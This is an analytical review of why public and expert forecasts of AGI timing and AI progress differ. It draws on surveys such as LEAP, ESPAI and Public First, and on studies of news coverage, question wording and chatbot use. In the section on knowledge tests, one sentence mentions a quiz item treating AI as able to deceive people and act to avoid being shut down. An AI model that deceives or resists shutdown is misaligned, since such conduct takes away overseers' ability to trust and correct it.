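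Few panelists are likely to have worked through this. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted to having misread it. titotal thought the public would be especially likely to get it wrong. If experts and the public misread the question in different ways, their expectations could look further apart or closer together than they are.

The institute corrected the paper to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended asking respondents to predict the panel's votes because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas the institute can count the votes and score the forecasts. titotal accepted that argument but recommended also asking panelists directly how likely they think each scenario is.

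Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objected that even the slow scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Metaculus users didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Panelists who expected less progress still had to choose among the three scenarios, and labelling so much progress "slow" may have made faster progress seem more plausible. "Slow" was the correct choice for these panelists because the institute had asked for the best match, but the label could still have affected their other answers.

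The dispute concerns one of the paper's 18 questions. The finding that experts usually expect faster progress doesn't depend on that question, since the forecasts for work hours, autonomous vehicles and mathematics scores come from separate ones. LEAP's AGI question also refers to the panel's future opinion, but respondents give the probability that a majority will agree, which is easier to interpret than a predicted share of votes.

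### Five groups and the same three scenarios

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used the same scenarios in a separate survey between October 2025 and February 2026. Several of the researchers also work on LEAP. The survey asked economists, AI industry professionals, AI policy professionals, superforecasters and members of the public for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match in 2030. This is close to the second of titotal's questions, so the answers are at least probabilities.

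The average answers are below, with the industry and policy professionals combined as "AI experts".

| Group | Respondents | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 52 | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 401 | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The public gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than any other group did, but it also gave the slow scenario a higher probability than the economists and AI experts did. Its answers were more evenly spread across the scenarios, not simply shifted toward faster progress. We would expect this if some people had little idea which scenario was likely and started from about a third for each.

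The differences between groups are also small compared with the disagreement within them. The middle half of AI experts gave the slow scenario probabilities from 16.5% to 60%. With only 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters, a few different respondents could have changed the order of the groups.

The people who finished the survey may not represent their groups well. It took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts completed it, compared with 29% of the public group. The public respondents came from CloudResearch Connect, an online platform for paid studies, and received $30 or $40 each. Like LEAP's public group, they were probably more patient than most Americans.

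LEAP's own panelists considered the three scenarios again in February 2026. The median expert and the median member of the public both assigned 20% to rapid progress, while the median superforecaster assigned it 15%. The public, which forecasts slower progress than experts elsewhere in LEAP, therefore doesn't do so on every broad question about AI progress, but the earlier confusion about the wording makes it hard to know how much weight this agreement deserves.

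The public in the survey by Karger and colleagues also did not expect powerful AI to have especially small effects. If the rapid scenario happens, the median member of the public expected the US economy to grow by 4.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 3.5% for the median economist and 5.3% for the median AI expert.

### When might AI have experiences of its own?

In another study, researchers and the public gave almost the same dates, though for a different milestone. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024. It asked when an AI system would have subjective experience, defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain.

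Some respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the others gave years for fixed probabilities. The medians were:

| Question | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such an AI existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year by which the chance is 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year by which the chance is 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year by which the chance is 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

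Dreksler and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the groups in the resulting median dates.

The groups differed more about whether AI would ever have subjective experience. The median member of the public saw a 25% chance that it never would, compared with 10% for the median researcher, a statistically significant difference. This matches the answers for fixed years, in which the public gave slightly higher chances than researchers did for the next decade but a lower chance for the whole century.

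The public's 90% date is 2075, 25 years earlier than the researchers'. This appears to contradict the finding above, but the public's date is particularly unreliable. People who gave years couldn't answer "never", so even those with serious doubts had to name a date, and such doubts were more common in the public sample.

The groups' agreement about when AI will have subjective experience may not extend to AGI. Most of the public thought that AI would need subjective experience to match humans as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task on Dreksler and colleagues' list that a majority of researchers thought required it. A researcher who gave 2050 for subjective experience could easily expect AGI decades earlier, while many members of the public would presumably expect the two much closer together.

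## Why do some polls put the public ahead of the experts and others behind?

The type of question seems to matter more than who is asked or when. Members of the public usually give earlier dates than experts for a machine described in broad terms, but expect slower progress than experts when asked about test scores, market shares or other specific measures. LEAP, which mostly asks about specific measures, is the main source for the finding that the public expects slower progress. Even in LEAP, the same public panel gave both kinds of answer, expecting faster progress than the experts in 21% of comparisons.

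The table compares the main surveys. Where a team surveyed only the public, the last column gives the HLMI date from the ESPAI survey closest in time.

| Survey | Definition | Question format | Treatment of "never" | Public sample | Public compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh, 2017 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | Years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Offered as an answer | 548 volunteer readers of a news website | Earlier by 22 years |
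| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than the median human | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years | Not offered; fitted curves assume HLMI comes eventually | 2,000 US adults, matched to the population | Earlier by 35 years |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | None given | Number of years from now | Left out of the median | 1,099 US adults, weighted to the census | Earlier by about 20 years |
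| Public First, 2024 | "As smart as a human" | Choice of decade | Offered as an answer | Representative sample of UK adults | Earlier than researchers, similar to Metaculus users |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, 2024 | All types of jobs, as well as humans | Yes or no, then a choice of periods | Counted in the percentages | 1,026 randomly chosen Swedes | Later, or earlier if "never" is left out |
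| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | AI with subjective experience | Half gave chances for fixed years, half gave years for fixed chances | Asked about separately | 838 US adults, representative | Same median date |
| Murphy and colleagues (LEAP), 2025 | Specific measures, such as test scores | Mostly forecasts for fixed years | Not applicable | 1,400 engaged US participants, weighted | Slower in 71% of comparisons |
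| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP), 2026 | 80% success at eight-hour software tasks | Year for a 50% chance | Not reported | LEAP's public group | Later by seven years |
| Karger and colleagues, 2025–2026 | Three scenarios for 2030 | Chance of each scenario | Not applicable | 401 users of a paid survey platform | Mixed |

Only four of these projects asked the public and the experts the same questions. The public's forecasts were earlier than the experts' in Walsh's survey, level with them in the survey on subjective experience, later in LEAP, and mixed in the survey by Karger and colleagues. The contradiction between polls therefore isn't just a result of comparing answers to different questions.

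Researchers have directly tested how some number formats change people's answers, and whether LEAP's less accurate public respondents expect faster progress. They have also asked people what human-level intelligence means. The rest of the evidence comes mainly from comparing surveys that differ in several ways.

### What "as smart as a human" means to people

Public First's 2024 poll found that half of British adults thought an AI would have to feel emotions to be as smart as a human. Only slightly more said it would need emotions to be conscious, so many people seem to make little distinction between intelligence and consciousness. Their idea of human-level AI requires more than the expert surveys' definitions do, at least when it comes to emotions, which should make their predicted dates later.

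Other people may have an easier standard. In the same poll, 45% were not confident that they could tell within a minute whether they were chatting with an AI, and about a third were not confident that they could do so within ten minutes. Someone who judges intelligence by conversation could reasonably conclude that AI has already reached human level, or soon will. Some people can therefore give very early dates and others very late ones in response to the same vague phrase.

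Nobody appears to have compared the dates predicted by people who think AGI requires emotions with those predicted by people who don't, or to have given randomly chosen members of the public different definitions of AGI. We know something about what people mean by AGI, but we can only infer how that affects the dates they predict.

The best evidence that wording could have a large enough effect to explain why polls disagree comes from experts. In a single survey, AI researchers' dates for HLMI and full automation of labor were 69 years apart. Metaculus users have also given forecasts that are hard to reconcile. According to the Sentience Institute, two of their forecasts in December 2023 together implied superintelligence in late 2028, almost four years before their date for AGI. The forecasts came from separate questions, each with its own rules.

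The choice of expert question can decide which group is ahead. In 2024, 47% of Britons expected an AI as smart as a human by the end of the 2030s. Those answers look early next to the researchers' date for HLMI, 2047, but they put the public behind Metaculus users, who gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. To reach parity, a machine only had to pass a conversation test with three human judges, which is arguably closer to being "as smart as a human" than HLMI is.

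Detailed definitions help, but people can still misread them. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in American classrooms because forecasters had interpreted it in opposing ways.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

Number format made the biggest difference in a question about human extinction. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the percentage chance of extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. When it asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X" in a follow-up survey, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

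Besides changing the format, the institute showed people ten examples of probabilities before they answered, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The examples may have encouraged them to give tiny numbers. The new median implies that extinction this century is less likely than a random newborn becoming president, which is hardly more convincing than 5%. The test shows that many people had no stable number in mind, but not which answer was closer to their real view.

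An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the forum post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, thought the effect was probably weaker among experts and superforecasters, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. If so, a percentage scale could make the public look more alarmed than experts, or more confident that AI will advance quickly, when the groups' underlying views are closer than they appear. This was the employee's opinion, and the comment did not report a test on experts.

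An effect this large is unlikely for AGI dates, because most people don't treat AGI as a one-in-a-million event. In the 2018 American poll, about 31% of those who gave a forecast put the chance of HLMI within ten years below 40%. Zhang and Dafoe recorded the highest of those answers as 30%. Suppose every one of these people had answered 30% but really meant zero. The average would then fall by about nine points:

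0.31 × 30 = 9.3 percentage points

Even with a drop of that size at each date, the public would still be almost 30 years ahead of the researchers. The format could explain more of the gap only if it also changed the answers of people who gave 40% or more. Nobody appears to have asked the public about AGI in the "1 in X" form.

Medians can also hide differences in how people use percentages. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that Americans' most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. Reporting that "the public" sees a 15% chance would therefore not reflect the most common answer.

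### When "fifty-fifty" means "no idea"

"Fifty-fifty" answers that really mean "no idea" can move the public's average in either direction, depending on how far ahead the question looks. If a share u of respondents answer 50% because they don't know, and the others give an average of p, the result is:

reported average = 0.5u + (1 − u)p

Suppose 40% of the public answer this way, and the other 60% agree with the experts.

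| Period | Experts' average | Public's average |
|---|---|---|
| Next ten years | 10% | 26% |
| Next 30 years | 50% | 50% |
| Next 80 years | 90% | 74% |

The public looks more optimistic than the experts about the next ten years and more sceptical about the next 80, even though nobody who has a view disagrees with the experts.

The survey on subjective experience has roughly this pattern, with the public ahead of researchers for 2034 but behind them for 2100. Dreksler and colleagues also asked respondents how confident they were in their forecasts, and the median was similar for the public (52%) and researchers (51%). So if many members of the public were guessing, their confidence ratings did not reflect it.

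The 2018 poll doesn't fit this pattern, because the public was more confident than researchers about both the near future and the distant future.

A similar crossover appeared in LEAP on a question where 50% has no special meaning. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI. The public's median for 2027 was 2.5%, compared with 1.6% for experts. The two medians did not differ significantly for 2030, and the public's forecast for 2040 was well below the experts'. Some people may expect steady growth where experts expect growth to accelerate. If so, the same people would be ahead of the experts on a question about next year and behind them on one about 2040.

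### Other effects of the question's form

Asking for years instead of probabilities doesn't always change the result. In ESPAI, researchers' dates differed by 17 years between the two forms. But when Dreksler and colleagues tried both forms on researchers and the public, they found no significant difference between the median forecasts. Their test combined the two groups, so it could have missed an effect on only one of them. Still, this direct test gives little reason to think that the choice between years and probabilities explains why the public is sometimes ahead of the experts and sometimes behind.

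LEAP also differs from ordinary polls in that respondents often see the current figure before they forecast a future one. They read, for example, that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours and that the best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, was 19%. On both questions, the public's median forecast for 2030 was closer to the current figure than the experts' was.

People who know little about a subject may stay closer to a number they have just been shown. That would lead the public to forecast slower progress than experts in LEAP, but it would not affect a poll that only asks when AGI will arrive. This can't be the whole explanation, because the public also gave lower answers when asked how AI would compare with electricity or the printing press, and there was no current figure for those answers to stay close to. The institute could test for the effect by showing the figures to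 only half of the panel.

### Who answers, and how carefully

Fairly direct evidence suggests that careless answers don't explain the public's slow forecasts in LEAP. Murphy and colleagues looked at members of the public who had made forecasts in other studies, and compared their past accuracy with their LEAP forecasts. The rank correlations were all weak, between −0.2 and 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how the forecasts ranked.

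Less accurate forecasters tended to expect faster progress on autonomous vehicles, drug discovery, AI's use of electricity and the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. But more accurate forecasters tended to expect more investment in AI and more use of AI companions. If the less accurate forecasters were removed, the public's forecast for autonomous vehicles, for example, would probably be slower and further from the experts' forecast.

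Less careful respondents might therefore contribute to the early dates in ordinary polls. The correlations are too weak to suggest an effect of decades, but they may not hold for ordinary polls, because nearly all of LEAP's public group had already shown unusual patience in earlier research. The median member spent 29 minutes on each survey of five or six questions, and accurate forecasters could win prizes. Murphy and colleagues also removed 35 members of the public who rushed through the surveys and wrote almost no explanation of their answers. The check therefore compares better and worse forecasters within a fairly careful group, and nobody has run it on typical poll respondents.

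More effort doesn't reliably lead people to forecast slower progress either. The survey by Karger and colleagues took eight hours on average, yet its public group gave rapid progress a higher chance than any of the expert groups did. That group and LEAP's public group both came from the same recruitment platform, CloudResearch Connect, and were similar, so the different questions are a more likely reason for the different results than differences between the groups.

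Who is in the sample may matter more in polls of the public than in polls of experts. Forecasts in LEAP vary partly because people disagree with one another and partly because each person considers a range of outcomes plausible. Disagreement between people accounts for 63% of the variation among the public, compared with 51% among experts. A poll that happened to reach a different mix of the public could therefore get a noticeably different median.

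The experts are also a selected group. In LEAP, 28% of the expert respondents had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. When Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences, their main findings did not change. Experts in different fields also gave similar answers, with significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, not far from what chance would produce. An unusual choice of experts is unlikely to explain why the public seems to expect slower progress than the experts in LEAP.

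### Did experts overtake the public?

The older polls and LEAP may both be right, if experts changed their minds while the public did not. This is partly what happened. The researchers' date for HLMI moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, while the repeated polls of Americans and Britons found little or no clear change.

But the researchers' shift is too small to reverse the order. Their move to 2047 closes only 14 of the original 35 years, so if the public had kept its 2018 date of 2026, it would still have been 21 years ahead of them in 2023. To end up behind, the public would have had to move its own date more than two decades later, and no repeated poll shows a shift close to that size. Dreksler and colleagues' review of opinion research lists the lack of high-quality tracking studies as one of the field's main gaps, so a smaller shift could have gone unnoticed.

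The gap in expected impact within LEAP widened because respondents changed their minds. But about five-sixths of the gap that the Forecasting Research Institute found in spring 2026 already existed in summer 2025.

The older pattern also shows some sign of surviving. In LEAP's first survey, the average member of the public predicted that 26% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030, compared with 23% for the average expert. The question was confusing and the difference is small, but it is larger than sampling error would explain. On this question about AI's abilities as a whole, the public was still slightly ahead in summer 2025, nearly two years after the survey in which AI researchers moved their dates. This is easier to explain by the type of question than by the passage of time.

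### Clever machines in an ordinary economy

People might give early dates for human-level AI but low forecasts for its effects if they think AI is already very clever, or soon will be, and still expect life to go on much as before. British answers partly fit this pattern. In Public First's 2024 poll, a fifth of adults thought an AI as smart as a human already existed. Yet when people compared AI with past technologies, they put it closest to the computer or the internet and below electricity and the printing press.

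Public First also asked Britons to suppose that someone developed a superintelligent AI within the next 30 years. About 27% thought it likely to radically accelerate economic growth, while 70% thought people would use it to create new weapons and 38% thought it would actively seek to destroy human civilisation. Many Britons therefore expect a superintelligence to change things, but more of them expect these dangers than an economic boom.

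The American survey by Karger and colleagues separates beliefs about AI's abilities from beliefs about its economic effects, which makes it a better test. On average, the public gave a 59% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Its median forecast for economic growth in the late 2020s was 2.4% a year, the same as the average over the five years to 2025.

However, economists also expected both capable AI and ordinary growth. They gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance and expected growth of 2.5%. The reason they mentioned most often was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. Because economists share this view with the public, it can explain a gap between the public and experts only if the public holds it more strongly.

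The evidence is mixed on whether the public expects AI to have smaller effects than economists do. In January 2025, 62.6% of American adults were working or looking for work. If AI progress is rapid, the median member of the public expects this share to fall to 57.7% by 2050, while the median economist expects it to fall to 55%. In the same scenario, however, the public expects faster economic growth than economists do.

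LEAP offers better support. Its public group predicted slightly more votes for the rapid scenario than experts did, but gave AI a much lower chance of mattering as much as electricity by 2040. We would expect these answers from people who expect AI to become capable but doubt that it will transform society.

That doubt can't explain LEAP's results on mathematics. Only 6% of the public, compared with 23% of experts, expected AI to solve at least 90% of the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2030. FrontierMath measures what AI can do, so expecting offices and factories to adopt AI slowly is no reason to forecast a lower score.

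## Did news coverage and chatbot use change what people expect?

Little evidence suggests that news coverage or chatbot use led the public to expect AGI much sooner, though both grew greatly after ChatGPT's release. The best evidence on news comes from a March 2024 experiment in which some Americans read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Their own estimates of when jobs would disappear hardly changed. The evidence on chatbots is weaker because it comes from surveys, which can't show whether using a chatbot changes anyone's mind.

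### How often the press wrote about AGI

The number of news articles about AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, but the share mentioning AGI stayed at about 1.9%. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and *The Times of India*. Between the six months before the release and the six months after, the monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, and the total number mentioning AGI rose from 15 to 100.

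Any given AI article was therefore no more likely than before to mention AGI, and about 98% still didn't. But someone who read the news in general would have come across AGI nearly seven times as often.

The share for the earlier period is uncertain because it is based on only 15 articles. If they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 3%. The count ends in May 2023, and nobody appears to have published a later one.

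The press did describe AI as dangerous more often after the release. Two coders read 400 sentences that contained words related to danger, half from before the release and half from after. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Many of the later sentences were about fraud or cheating in exams, or about unspecified AI risks. Such coverage could make people more worried without giving them any reason to expect AGI sooner. This fits the AIMS surveys, in which Americans' worries about AI grew more clearly than their expectations of it.

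Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted articles about AI in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from 2010 to 2024. Coverage grew steadily from about 2016, peaked in 2019, declined, and then surged in 2023. The first AIMS survey, in late 2021, came during the decline, and the second came during the surge. Between the two, the average chance respondents gave to sentient AI within 100 years rose by only four points, and it is unclear how far their expected date moved. If the amount of coverage strongly affected what people expect, their answers should have changed a lot.

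The public was already giving early dates before ChatGPT. Americans polled by Zhang and Dafoe in June 2018 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2026, when newspaper coverage was still growing towards its first peak.

### Whose forecasts the press repeats

After ChatGPT's release, journalists more often reported what powerful people said about AI. Ryazanov and colleagues used software to label the situations described in sentences about AI. Labels for someone making a statement rose from 2.5% to 3.5% of all labels, and those for leaders, such as executives and politicians, rose from 0.6% to 1.1%. The researchers didn't record who was speaking or whether they gave a date for AGI.

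Journalists also relied on a narrow group of sources before ChatGPT. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Brennen and others, which found that the ten most-cited AI scholars received 70% of the media coverage given to AI scholars in the US and the UK over 30 years. It also found that the press favored industry experts over university experts.

Vicsek and colleagues analysed in detail 208 newspaper articles about AI from the year to June 2022. The newspapers were generally cautious and wrote more about AI's current uses than about its distant future. Articles were more positive when they cited only developers or sellers discussing their own products. However, the articles predate ChatGPT, and the study measured their tone, not the dates their sources gave for AGI.

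Some journalists believe that the press repeats company executives too readily. Kayser-Bril (2024), who was head of journalism at the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, wrote in *How Not to* that many European outlets had taken their story about AGI from the heads of Silicon Valley companies. This is an opinion, not a measurement. Kayser-Bril had tried to analyse newspaper coverage of AI with ChatGPT, but the attempt failed.

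News coverage sometimes challenges executives' forecasts. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* lists predictions by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Amodei, for example, predicted systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The article then contrasts these predictions with a survey of experts who expected slower progress. A reader of such an article could adopt either view. One article can't show what is typical, and nobody appears to have counted how often the press repeats executives' AGI dates compared with researchers' dates.

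Other coverage may have made people surer that powerful AI is coming without suggesting when it would arrive. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023 and found that journalists often presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. In *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins analysed 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 and called the portrayal of AI "complex and at times paradoxical".

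### Where people get their information

News websites are apparently not people's main source of information about AI. In autumn 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) lists the top sources as social media, traditional news media and science communicators. The analyses of newspapers and news sites therefore miss much of what people see, including forecasts that executives post on social media.

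Social media and entertainment were already important sources of information about AI before ChatGPT. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a survey in which 58% of respondents said they learned about AI from films, television and social media.

Bryson Gillette also asked when "expert-level AI" would arrive, describing it as AI that performs as well as skilled human experts on a wide range of tasks, such as running research projects and treating patients. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49% of respondents expected it within two years, or by autumn 2027. The same share expected AI that far exceeds the best humans to arrive within five years.

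These are the most recent American dates for anything close to AGI, and they are almost as early as the two-year median in AIMS. The definition was much more demanding than the undefined "AGI" in AIMS, so vague wording can't be the only reason polls get such early answers. But the questionnaire may have encouraged early answers, because before giving a date, respondents read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on expert-level AI, then judged a list of its benefits and risks.

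Respondents didn't accept everything they read, though. The description of superhuman AI included the claim that many AI researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, but few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

### Do people who know more expect more?

The answer in this poll depends on how it measures knowledge. Bryson Gillette asked people to rate their own knowledge of AI, and also tested them with 16 questions about what AI could already do. Of those polled, 24% got at least 12 right. The table shows how many in each group thought expert-level AI would be developed and how many thought it would be prevented. The rest weren't sure.

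| Group | Will be developed | Will be prevented |
|---|---|---|
| High test score | 86% | 8% |
| Moderate test score | 74% | 16% |
| Low test score | 59% | 26% |
| Says they have advanced or expert knowledge | 71% | 25% |
| Says they have working knowledge | 78% | 15% |
| Says they have basic understanding | 76% | 12% |
| Says they have no knowledge | 65% | 13% |

People who scored well on the test were much more likely to expect expert-level AI. But people who called themselves advanced or expert were less likely to expect it than people with a basic understanding. They were also almost as likely as the low scorers to think it would be prevented.

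The test itself may explain part of the link with test scores. Respondents gained points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who think AI is very capable would tend to get those questions right even if they had read little about it, and would also tend to expect more from AI in the future.

High scorers mainly followed science communicators and traditional news, while moderate and low scorers mainly followed social media and traditional news. High scorers were also older, more educated and better paid than average. Adults with degrees or high incomes were more likely to expect expert-level AI in any case, so the difference in sources doesn't show that science communicators persuade people that advanced AI is coming.

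These comparisons show whether people expect expert-level AI to arrive, not when. In a survey of Swedes by Fors Connolly and colleagues, knowledge made almost no difference to when people expected machines that do all jobs. In GovAI's 2018 poll, Americans with computing or engineering degrees gave only somewhat later dates than others.

### What happens when people read a forecast

An experiment avoids the problem that people choose their own news. Baobao Zhang, one of the researchers behind the 2018 American poll, and Anil Menon randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The text gave the year as 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no forecast.

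Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's jobs. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the forecasts did not meaningfully change these estimates, although people who had read about rapid AI progress predicted automation somewhat sooner. News that AI is improving may therefore influence people more than an expert's predicted date.

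UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) states in its abstract that forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs. Reading any forecast did raise concern when Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, but only the 2060 forecast raised it significantly on its own. They suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than claims of imminent disruption.

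Less than a year earlier, however, AIMS respondents had given a median of two years for AGI. If many Americans thought AGI would arrive by 2025, a forecast of transformative AI in 2026 should not have seemed far-fetched. The two surveys reached different people, but the contrast suggests that those who give very early dates for "AGI" often aren't thinking of a machine that could take most jobs.

The experiment is a limited test of news coverage. Menon and Zhang measured when people expected job losses, not AGI, and participants read only one short text. By March 2024, the comparison group had already lived through more than a year of news about ChatGPT, so the experiment shows the effect of one more forecast, not of all that coverage. With about 600 people in each group, it could also have missed a small change.

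Even so, the earliest and latest forecasts were 34 years apart. If dates in the news had a strong and immediate effect, a gap that large should have made the effect easy to see.

### Science fiction and other media

Films influence how people picture AI, but there is little evidence that they influence when people expect it. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told Rob Wiblin in an interview that a notable share of people who answered Pew's open-ended questions about AI mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

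People can mention a film without expecting its plot to come true. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–2022 and half in 2024–2025. None were studying science or engineering. The researchers asked the students to imagine a very good and a very bad future with AI, and separately asked what they thought would actually happen.

The students described bad futures easily, often by naming a film. About a third used a title as shorthand, such as "Like the Matrix!", and assumed the interviewer would understand. They found good futures much harder to describe. They didn't usually treat the films as predictions, but many thought milder versions of the same problems could occur.

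Because the students were young, educated and from one city, the study can't show how common these views are. It does suggest why people can imagine human-level AI vividly without expecting it soon. A student can describe a robot uprising in detail because the scene is familiar, and still think it unlikely.

A larger survey of 1,900 US adults by the University of Delaware found that 67% of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more development of AI, compared with 55% of people who don't watch science fiction. Frequent viewers were more supportive even though many of the machines in these stories are dangerous, perhaps because people who already like technology watch more science fiction.

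Brewer and Cuddy, in *Who thinks we’ll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, looked at more speculative technologies in a survey of 1,015 Americans. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of uploading human minds to computers, and those who became more absorbed in the stories were more supportive of making other planets habitable. These findings are about support for the technologies, not when people expect them to arrive.

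Following technology news has a similar relationship with attitudes toward AI. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) found that people who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI as social progress, and also more likely to describe it as a Pandora's box, something people can't control once they release it. Following the news seems to have given people more ways to talk about AI without making them all more positive or all more negative about it.

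In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) ran a true experiment, showing 1,035 Americans different tweets about AI image generators. Its use of tweets matters because social media is a leading source of information about AI. But the experiment measured opinions about image generators, so it can't show whether posts about AGI change when people expect it.

### What using a chatbot might do

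Chatbot use grew quickly. In March 2023, 32% of British adults told Public First they had used ChatGPT, including 46% of those under 35. The share who had used it more than once rose from 19% that month to 43% in the first half of 2024. In the American poll from autumn 2025, 46% of respondents used AI tools at least weekly, and 44% had used them very little or not at all.

Using a chatbot could make AGI seem closer. Chatbots answer in clear sentences, can refer back to what the user wrote earlier and can discuss almost any subject. People who see conversation as the mark of human intelligence may decide that chatbots need only small improvements to become AGI. Journalists may strengthen this impression by describing AI in human terms. Ryazanov and colleagues found that phrases such as "AI said" became markedly more common after ChatGPT appeared, although the overall share of sentences describing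 AI in human terms fell.

Using chatbots could also lead people to expect human-level AI later. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own job may notice invented facts, bad arithmetic or advice that no experienced colleague would give. If these mistakes continue for months, human-level AI may start to seem further away than it did when they read the headlines.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on what people use chatbots for. In 2024, about two-thirds of British users had asked one to explain something, and around half had used one to help with ideas or writing. People who need something explained will have trouble spotting mistakes in the explanation, so casual users may notice a chatbot's fluency more than its errors. People who use a chatbot for work they know well are more likely to notice both.

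British adults didn't seem to have learned much about chatbots' weaknesses by then. Many thought AI models were good at maths and weak at sounding sympathetic, which Public First described as almost the opposite of how the models of 2024 performed. These respondents may have been relying on an older idea of computers. If a year of chatbots had not changed that idea, it may not have changed when they expected AGI either.

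The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that the more often people use ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attribute to it. This could affect when people expect human-level AI. Many Britons think human-level AI would need emotions, so if talking to ChatGPT convinces them that it has feelings, they lose one of their main reasons for thinking such AI is far away.

But Colombatto and Fleming's finding is a correlation. People who sense a mind in chatbots may enjoy them more and so use them more often.

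### A rough test from Britain

Public First's two British polls show what happened to expectations while ChatGPT use was spreading.

| Answer | March 2023 | First half of 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had used ChatGPT more than once | 19% | 43% | +24 points |
| Said AI was developing faster than they expected | 38% | 54% | +16 points |
| Expected an AI as smart as a human by the end of the 2030s | 49% | 47% | −2 points |

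If chatbots had a large effect on expected dates, it should have shown up here. Suppose the 24% of adults who became repeat users were typical of the population. About half of them, or 12% of adults, would already have expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s. The other half could have come to expect it by then after using ChatGPT.

If a third of the 12% who could have moved had brought their dates forward, and nobody else had changed their mind, the total would have risen from 49% to 53%. Instead it fell to 47%. If the second poll was about as large as the first, sampling error could account for a difference of roughly three points in either direction, so the true rise was probably no more than one point. On these assumptions, ChatGPT brought forward the dates of no more than about one in 12 of the people who could have moved.

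The calculation measures only the net change. If fluent answers persuaded 5% of adults to expect human-level AI before 2040, and errors persuaded 7% to stop expecting it, the total would also fall by two points. Large effects that offset each other would look like no effect. The total also misses anyone whose expected date moved earlier within the 2030s.

The figures also provide little evidence about heavy use. Although 43% had used ChatGPT more than once, only 13% used any such chatbot regularly. Over 40% of people who used the various tools had started within the previous three months, so many may not have had time to form a settled view.

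### Dates, attitudes and causes

Most of the studies that compare people by their media or chatbot use don't ask for a date. The table shows which ones do.

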